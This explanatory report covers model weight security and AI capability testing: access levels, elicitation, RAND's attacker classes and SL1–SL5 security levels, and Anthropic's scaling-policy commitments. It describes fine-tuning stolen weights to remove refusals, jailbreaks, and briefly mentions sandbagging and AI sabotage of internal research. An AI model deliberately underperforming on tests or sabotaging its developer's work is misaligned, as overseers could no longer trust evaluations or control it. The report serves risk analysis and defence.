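# Capability thresholds, model weight security and the access that AI evaluations should assume

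## Why does the security of a model's weights matter for testing it?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or an intruder break into a computer network. Many of these companies have also promised to guard a model more closely once its abilities pass certain levels. They mainly guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. This security matters for testing because a test result shows what someone with a particular kind of access got the model to do, and security affects who else can get greater access.

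### Weights and the service around them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs become useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in files that cost little to copy.

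Most people use a model without access to the files that contain its weights. They send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The model runs on the company's servers, and only the answer comes back. This lets the company screen requests and answers, keep records, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These measures, together with training the model to refuse harmful requests, are the model's safeguards.

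Stealing a model's weights strips away only some of its safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account controls are separate software on the company's machines, so a thief who copies the weights leaves them behind. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so the thief has to undo it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data of one's own choosing. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer, points out that fine-tuning would work even if developers learned to make refusals proof against jailbreaks, the patterns of wording that trick a model into breaking its rules.

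Suppose a company trains a model that has enough knowledge of biology to coach a novice through making a dangerous virus, but that refuses when users ask for such help. Because the knowledge is still in the weights, a thief who copies them only has to train the model a little further, on examples of requests followed by full answers, to make it comply.

Developers treat a model and its safeguards as separable. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

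### The ladder of access

Between an ordinary customer and a thief with the files there are intermediate positions. The table sets them out from least to most access.

| Kind of access | What it lets a person do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access with safeguards | Send inputs and read outputs, with refusals and filters in force | The model refuses, unless the user finds a jailbreak |
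| Safeguard-free access | Send inputs and read outputs, with refusals and filters off | The model answers as well as its existing training allows |
| Fine-tuning access | Train the model further on chosen data | The person can train refusals away and also drill the model on virology |
| Weight access | Run the model without limit, fine-tune it in any way, inspect and change its internals | The thief can do all of this unobserved, and the company cannot take the copy back |

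Testers mostly study a model without safeguards by using a helpful-only version, which is trained to comply with requests. This helps them tell whether a model that refuses a task is also unable to do it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running political influence campaigns in July 2026, the fully trained model refused, which didn't show whether it was capable of running one. The helpful-only version tried but was well below the skill needed to run such a campaign on its own.

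However, a helpful-only model does not reproduce everything that fine-tuning can do. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, but it can also make a model better at the task by teaching it new facts or bringing out skills that ordinary prompting does not. The thief in the example may want both. A customer who buys fine-tuning through a company's API can do less than the table's third row might suggest, because the company can inspect the training data and keep its filters running on the fine-tuned model.

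*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' possible access somewhat differently, into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access covers the first two rows of the table, since a person querying a helpful-only model still only sends and reads text. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on custom data and a partial view of the model's internal states. White-box access adds full views of those states and more freedom in how to train. A developer can provide much of this through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Even a white-box tester may therefore face supervision and limits on time and computing power that a thief would not.

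A person with a model's weights can do everything that people with less access can do, and more. The best result obtainable from the model therefore stays the same or improves with more access, and how much it improves has to be measured. So a test result means little unless it is reported with the level of access the testers had. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion about audits of AI systems generally.

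### Elicitation, and why a test score is a lower bound

A tester's access determines which techniques they can use for elicitation, the skilled work of drawing out a model's full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common ones. Testers write prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into parts, and they give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They also build a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated rounds of work. According to AISI, research has found that such techniques can improve a model about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

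An older case shows how badly a test can underestimate a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes results from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. At first GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then built a better scaffold, called Project Naptime, and the same model, with its weights unchanged, exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

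Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and most tests stop a model after a set number. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit well beyond the usual level and let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, average scores rose by about 12 percentage points as the limit went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain between 1 million and 10 million tokens was about as large, though it rests on only 12 problems. Scores on a medical benchmark and a programming benchmark rose by only 0.3 points each. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

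Some of this gain would not carry over to an attacker. A model got credit if any of its submissions was right, and in half of the runs on the non-hacking benchmarks it received feedback after each submission on whether it was right. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam fell to about 8 points. A would-be weapon maker has no answer key, though a hacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last.

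This is why people who run such tests call a score a lower bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do it. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, lacked a tool, received a poor prompt, or deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish an upper bound because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit.

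The bound applies only to the tasks on the test, not to danger in the world. A model may be reproducing answers from its training data, or it may answer questions about laboratory work well but be of little help to someone doing that work. A high score can therefore overstate the danger, just as a low one can understate it. For misuse by people, testers need to find at least as much of a model's latent capability as an attacker would, but not necessarily all of it.

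### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, calls for stronger protection. Policies built on these thresholds are if-then commitments. If a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. These commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if they arrive. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated policies for managing such risks in 2025, many of them in this form. Most such efforts are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

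The Carnegie Endowment gives an example similar to the one above. A model crosses the threshold if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This hypothetical person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

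The storage condition is defined against a particular attacker. Protection that is enough against a terrorist group may hardly slow down a foreign intelligence service, so "secure" is meaningful only when the attacker is specified. RAND, an American research institute, based its five security levels on this idea.

The ideal experiment for testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold would give novices the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. That experiment is too dangerous to run, so developers use proxies, either laboratory exercises with harmless organisms or, much more often, written questions that are easier than the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses the results. The developer maps the threshold to a score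 on a set of test tasks. If the model scores lower, the developer argues that it lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special protection.

That argument relies on tests not finding a capability, but the model may have a capability that the testers failed to elicit. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, which means putting the protections in place when tests suggest that the model is near a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has crossed it. But a buffer only works if developers know roughly how large the error could be, and that depends partly on what an attacker could do with the model that the testers did not.

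### From security back to testing

Under an if-then commitment, the more dangerous a model's abilities are, the better the company must guard its weights. It is easier to overlook that the security of the weights also affects how much anyone can rely on a reassuring test result.

In the virus example, suppose the company tests its model only through the ordinary interface. The model refuses the questions, scores near zero and falls below the threshold, so the company keeps its existing security, which would stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence service. An intelligence service then copies the weights, trains the model to stop refusing and can use it as an adviser. The company followed its policy, but the policy failed because the test measured only what a customer could get from the model.

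This is a simplified case, since a developer that tests a helpful-only model will not mistake a refusal for ignorance. A milder form of the problem remains, because a capable thief can fine-tune the model, use large token budgets and work on it for months. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's own testers. For safeguard tests, they propose to compensate by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

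Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that testers can vouch for a model's safety against misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding its dangerous abilities. Access to fine-tuning and to models without safety training can give testers that advantage, provided that attackers have neither. If the weights leak, attackers have much the same access as the testers, and a state may have more money and expertise than any test team. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that relies on the testers' privileged access therefore holds only if nobody steals the weights.

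If a team fine-tunes the virus model, works hard and still gets no useful advice from it, that is strong evidence of safety as long as outsiders can reach the model only through a filtered service. But if a state could take the weights, the result shows only that one well-equipped team failed. The state might be better equipped and succeed.

Testing with deeper access takes staff and time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that giving outside testers more access can create new ways to steal the weights. The central question is therefore about policy as well as measurement. If a company's security would probably not stop a given attacker from taking a model's weights, should tests of that model assume the access that the attacker would then have?

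## What do RAND's security levels measure?

The usual scale for judging whether the security around model weights would stop a given attacker comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024. It defines five classes of attacker and five matching levels of protection. These are based on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies, government security specialists and experts on insider threats, and on a search of public records for real cases of each kind of attack.

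### Five classes of attacker

The classes, called operational capacities, run from OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation rather than an organisation, because the same intelligence service may spend a few weeks on one target and several years on another.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and skill | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
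| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state groups on ordinary operations | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

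The budget covers only the operation itself. Attackers from OC2 upwards also bring tools they already own, and those in OC4 and OC5 have the powers of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The price of an attack is therefore a poor guide to who can afford it. For example, a state that has already found a way into a widely used program can reuse that method at little extra cost.

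RAND's OC3 class includes both crime syndicates and insiders, such as an angry senior researcher. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already works inside the organization. RAND groups them because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

By the same estimate, the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a state could steal a particular model's weights thus depends on how badly it wants them as well as on its skill. The definitions also refer to operations "comparable to" a certain number of skilled people. A small gang with software that does the work of ten professionals therefore belongs in OC3, so better hacking tools can move attackers up the scale.

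### The attack routes and their odds

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Four of these categories are ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, defeating the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten copy. The other five are weaknesses particular to AI systems, access to isolated networks or hidden signals, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone bribes an employee.

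For each route, the experts scored each class of attacker from 1 to 5, in steps of 20 percentage points. The row for finding existing flaws in a company's machine-learning software looks like this:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of success | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

An amateur would probably fail at this, and a good crime syndicate would probably succeed. OC3 and OC4 can still differ in how dangerous they are despite their equal scores, because the bands are wide and each score reflects the actor in the class who is best at that attack.

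RAND used these scores to help decide which measures went into each security level. As a starting rule, it placed the defence against a route at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. In the row above, that attacker is OC2, so the defence starts at SL2. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so it becomes a concern at SL3. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 but 3 for OC4, so it becomes a concern at SL4. RAND then adjusted the results over several rounds with the experts. In nine of the 38 rows (eight, according to the accompanying text), the first three classes all score 1 and a state scores higher. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those routes.

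Each score in the table estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. An operation counts as a success if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if no weights are stolen, so a score is not the chance that a state will steal a model. A theft that needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, succeeds only 34% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the odds, so five independent attempts with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers and defenders learn from them, so neither figure is a forecast.

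The scores are also less certain than they look. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and each score is a rounded estimate of where opinion centred, not an average. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about espionage, physical entry and what states can do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence is therefore weakest for the attackers who matter most here, and RAND warns that its estimates may be too low.

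### From SL1 to SL5

RAND (2024) gives each security level a goal and a benchmark. The goal is the class of attacker the level should thwart, and the benchmark is a list of measures that experts consider the minimum for reaching that goal. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 should stop attacks by amateurs. A company can reach it largely by using modern commercial products properly, with multifactor login, regular software updates and basic staff training. At this level, RAND advises companies to buy security products rather than build their own, because home-made systems tend to add more flaws than they remove.

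SL2 should stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target. A company at this level keeps weights on its servers and never on staff laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and has outsiders review its defences. Reaching SL2 mostly means applying standard security practices everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

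SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Only a limited number of people may work with the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. The company also runs a programme to detect disloyal staff and sets up two independent layers of defence so that a single failure does not expose the weights. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

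SL4 should thwart most ordinary operations by leading states. At this level, the company builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of trusting software. For example, it physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because a model's answers are small and its weights are very large, a low limit can let the answers through while making theft very slow. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 116 days to leave. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this limit. Some found it extremely useful, while others thought it both ineffective and harmful to normal work. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of defence and for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a processor is using it.

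SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The weights, except for the copies that serve users, are kept on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised, security matches what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence, and the weights have eight independent layers of defence. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

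The wording of the goals weakens at the top of the scale. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most ordinary state operations. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. A reasonable expert might defend that claim without thinking the system would probably hold.

### What a level leaves open

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3's goal because someone left an extra copy of the weights on a less secure server. Another company could meet the goal by different means. The lists are therefore better evidence of poor security than of good security. A company that lacks most of the SL3 measures almost certainly cannot stop a crime syndicate from stealing the weights.

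No one certifies that a company has reached a given security level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts both companies at or just below SL3, but that rating comes from two people familiar with the matter. Another RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce their security standards found that a working regime needs capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Of these, the 2024 benchmarks provide only a draft of the security requirements.

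The scale also does not specify which level a given model needs, such as whether a model able to coach a novice through making a virus needs SL3 or SL4. That depends on who would want the model, what they would do with it and how much society will spend to stop them. RAND leaves those judgements to developers and governments, some of whom have since written the levels into their policies.

The 2024 definitions use the word "likely" without giving a percentage or a period of time, though a system that will probably survive one attack may well not survive ten years of them. In an online discussion of SL5, one commenter suggested a more exact reading: an 80 to 90% chance of holding for two years, even when the theft is among the three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year. If the risk stayed constant, that would mean a 5 to 11% chance of theft each year, and 23 to 43% over five years. The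 figures are one person's proposal, but they make the standard concrete enough to debate and show that even a system at the top of the scale could lose its weights.

Some experts would reject any such number because they believe no protection can reliably stop a state. The people RAND interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against everyone. In the press release from RAND (2024), Sella Nevo, one of the report's authors, conceded that security in a field like AI "is never perfect". Past breaches partly support the pessimists, since intruders have got into American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had invested heavily in security. But a state can mount only a handful of OC5 operations. If stealing a model's weights would use up one of them, the state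 may choose another target, or may succeed only after the model is out of date. The case for strong protection therefore largely holds, even though such protection cannot guarantee security.

The scale mostly leaves out attacks by a company's own government. RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that works in secret, and RAND notes that a company would find it much harder to resist a home government willing to use its powers against the company.

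### Turning the benchmarks into standards

Since 2024, several groups have tried to turn the benchmarks into instructions that a company could follow. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against the 31 attack routes it rates as highly feasible. It adapts these controls from a general catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes. A company should be able to introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

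SL5 takes much longer. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft has 43 controls and omits most of what SL5 requires, because it starts with work that a company must begin years ahead, such as constructing shielded buildings and setting up staff vetting. Chips also need early work, because current commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections and chipmakers can add them only while designing a chip.

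In the draft's design, the company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, smaller isolated zones hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send a model requests, but a physical limit on outgoing data keeps the weights from leaving with the answers. Because of this limit, a company that trains one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may then be infeasible.

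A model on an isolated network cannot serve the public. The draft is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. However, the SL5 Task Force expects in its project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that developers on the default path will reach that stage before they reach SL5.

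Thiergart and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned, and it is unclear whether long-distance connections between sites can withstand an attack by a state. Under the draft, a company's own security chief can approve its buildings, though they ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Each company also decides which of its models need SL5. The most detailed plan for the top level of the 2024 scale therefore still lacks a certificate and a link to capabilities, as the scale itself does.

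SL5 may be closer for models that a company has finished training and only needs to run. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 facilities to run such models, which would use proven technologies and include links that physically carry data in only one direction. This is more optimistic than the 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not possible. However, it is still a design, and limited connectivity and software that operators cannot freely change would make such a facility unsuitable for many ordinary uses.

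### Stealing the methods instead of the weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. A company that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose much of what makes its models good if this knowledge leaked. The techniques are very valuable because, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

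The new scale has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker, and it covers 44 attack routes. The original levels are renamed WSL1 to WSL5, with the W for weights, to keep the two scales apart. A company may aim for a different level on each scale, for instance WSL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its methods, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

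Methods are harder to contain than weights, which are large files that a company can keep in a few places and send out only slowly. An important idea may fit into a short conversation, and it also exists in code, documents and the memories of everyone who worked on it. The limit on outgoing data that protects weights at SL4 does not stop an employee from explaining a training technique at a conference. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Their main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few employees know the whole method, which at ISL4 and ISL5 could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication. Security is therefore likely to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights.

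An attacker who steals the weights has a working model and needs only the computers to run it, while one who steals the methods still has to train a model, which takes data and a great deal of computing power. A state with that data and computing power could train a model with similar abilities, but the original developer would never have tested it.

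## How has Anthropic tied weight security to capability?

RAND's scale grades a company's protection but does not specify how much protection a given model needs. Anthropic began to address that question for its own models in September 2023, eight months before RAND published the scale, when its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy, which Anthropic has since revised eight times, matches dangerous abilities to protections, including protection of the weights. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to meet a security standard to train or deploy a model past a capability threshold. Since then, it has recommended protection against states to the whole industry but does not promise to follow that recommendation alone.

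### Security as a condition of training

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic sorted both models and their protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept that commitment but introduced separate capability thresholds, and ASLs then referred only to sets of protections. Each set has a deployment standard against misuse by users and a security standard against theft of the weights.

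The last policy of this kind, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon | ASL-3 |
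| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | ASL-4 at minimum |

ASL-2 security, the default, should stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 should stop most non-state attackers. ASL-4 should stop states, but Anthropic left it largely undefined.

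Anthropic did quantify "dramatically". It estimated that the best models gained as much each year between 2018 and 2024 as they would have from 35 times more computing power. Growth in actual computing power contributed a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8, and improvements after the main training about 3. Two years of such progress in a single year, or 35 × 35, would cross the threshold. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000.

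The policy also set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 security before the company had it. Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network with no other purpose. If no stopgap worked, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any other model that was becoming as capable, until the security standard was in place. Training could resume before the deployment standard was ready, presumably because a model in training has no customers who could misuse it, but its weights can already be stolen.

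A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### Whom ASL-3 should stop

The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by political hackers, organised crime, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and by about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

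Anthropic leaves these attackers out because it does not expect the model to make them much more dangerous. A model that can coach a novice through making a virus helps him a great deal but adds little for a state with its own weapons scientists. Excluding states therefore depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic had to confirm through further tests that a model under ASL-3 was well short of the next thresholds, such as CBRN-4. If those tests missed an ability that a state could use, the company would have been wrong to exclude states from the attackers it guards against. For this reason, it told its testers to assume that someone might steal the weights.

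Despite their similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 differ, most clearly on insiders. SL3 is meant to stop a disloyal senior researcher. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect in March 2025, ASL-3 came close to this, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May 2025, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 still covers employees who cannot get such access.

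Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. At AI R&D-4, the main worry is an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft. The argument about large numbers of users holds if a thief keeps the copy private, but it is weaker if an employee posts the weights online, because anyone with enough computers could then run the model and Anthropic could not fix the leak as it can fix a jailbreak.

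### Activation with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Under the policy, failing to rule out a threshold had the same effect as crossing it, so Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough for weaker security.

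Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security work, which included more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, any employee must use a physical key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access expires. Company laptops run only approved software. Anthropic also introduced a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure that RAND's experts had disagreed about at SL4. About 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks, just inside the standard's expected range of 5 to 10%. Anthropic expected this first attempt to have flaws, and adopting the controls does not show that they would stop the attackers in scope.

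In the same report, Anthropic explained that its scenarios for weapons misuse require the kind of persistent, unmonitored access that stolen weights would give. This makes excluding insiders harder to defend, even if jailbreaks are the more likely route.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral condition

By early 2026, Anthropic was having trouble telling whether its models had crossed the thresholds. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite.

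Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low. However, the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to resolve this uncertainty. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few. US politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.

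The reason most relevant to weight security is that one company might be unable to achieve the protections required at higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. But Anthropic had not settled what ASL-4, the next level in its own policy, would require, and could have defined it as something like SL4. The company considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

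Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In version 3.0, Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do itself from what it believes the whole industry should do. It uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has. For future models, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make instead of listing controls. For instance, a developer should be able to argue that a certain kind of attacker could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

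### The table in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, sets out both columns for four thresholds. The table below gives the parts about weight theft.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
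| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Security roughly at SL4 |
| AI systems with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | No measure against theft |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Research into extreme security; records and AI monitoring of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus protection against insiders |

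The recommended precautions for known weapons include central control over software updates and outside applications. Anthropic's own plan goes further here than its advice, because ASL-3 is meant to protect against organised crime as well as opportunists.

For new weapons, by contrast, Anthropic recommends stronger security to developers in general than it promises for itself. A model reaches this threshold if it lets a team with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs do what would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons concerned could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers secure such a model roughly to SL4, but for its own models it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by a state that targets the company. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had expected to apply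 ASL-4 at the nearest equivalent threshold.

Sabotage by an AI system does not depend on anyone taking the weights, so the recommendations in the third row concern internal restrictions, code review and monitoring.

For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user or thief could cause a catastrophe with the model, even with the backing of a top-tier state. It also recommends that developers be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This is much stricter than the standard Anthropic set for itself in May 2025, but it applies to more dangerous models and is only a recommendation.

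Both SL4 recommendations depend on who else has accepted safety rules. Under both, security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, enforced safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both joined one, an American company might need to prepare only for criminals and states that had stayed out. Without a regime, the most capable states count as attackers, so this condition can raise the requirement above SL4 as well as lower it.

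Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected. Anthropic warns that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either case applies.

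### Security goals in the Roadmap

Anthropic details its own plan in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to meet it.

Anthropic's main security goal is "leveling up across the board". It has a private list of improvements to its internal systems and aims to complete a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines in them, because it is building more of its own facilities. A related goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to record all critical AI development work in one place and have AI systems search the records for signs of theft or sabotage.

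Anthropic has also set goals for what it calls moonshot projects, which are meant to defend against attackers with the resources of a leading state. Its *Previous goals* lists seven candidates from February 2026, including a study of confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, and a pilot for vetting staff in high-risk jobs. In April, the company chose two projects. One was a small-scale trial of doing research under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was a way to prove that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an intruder had altered the model.

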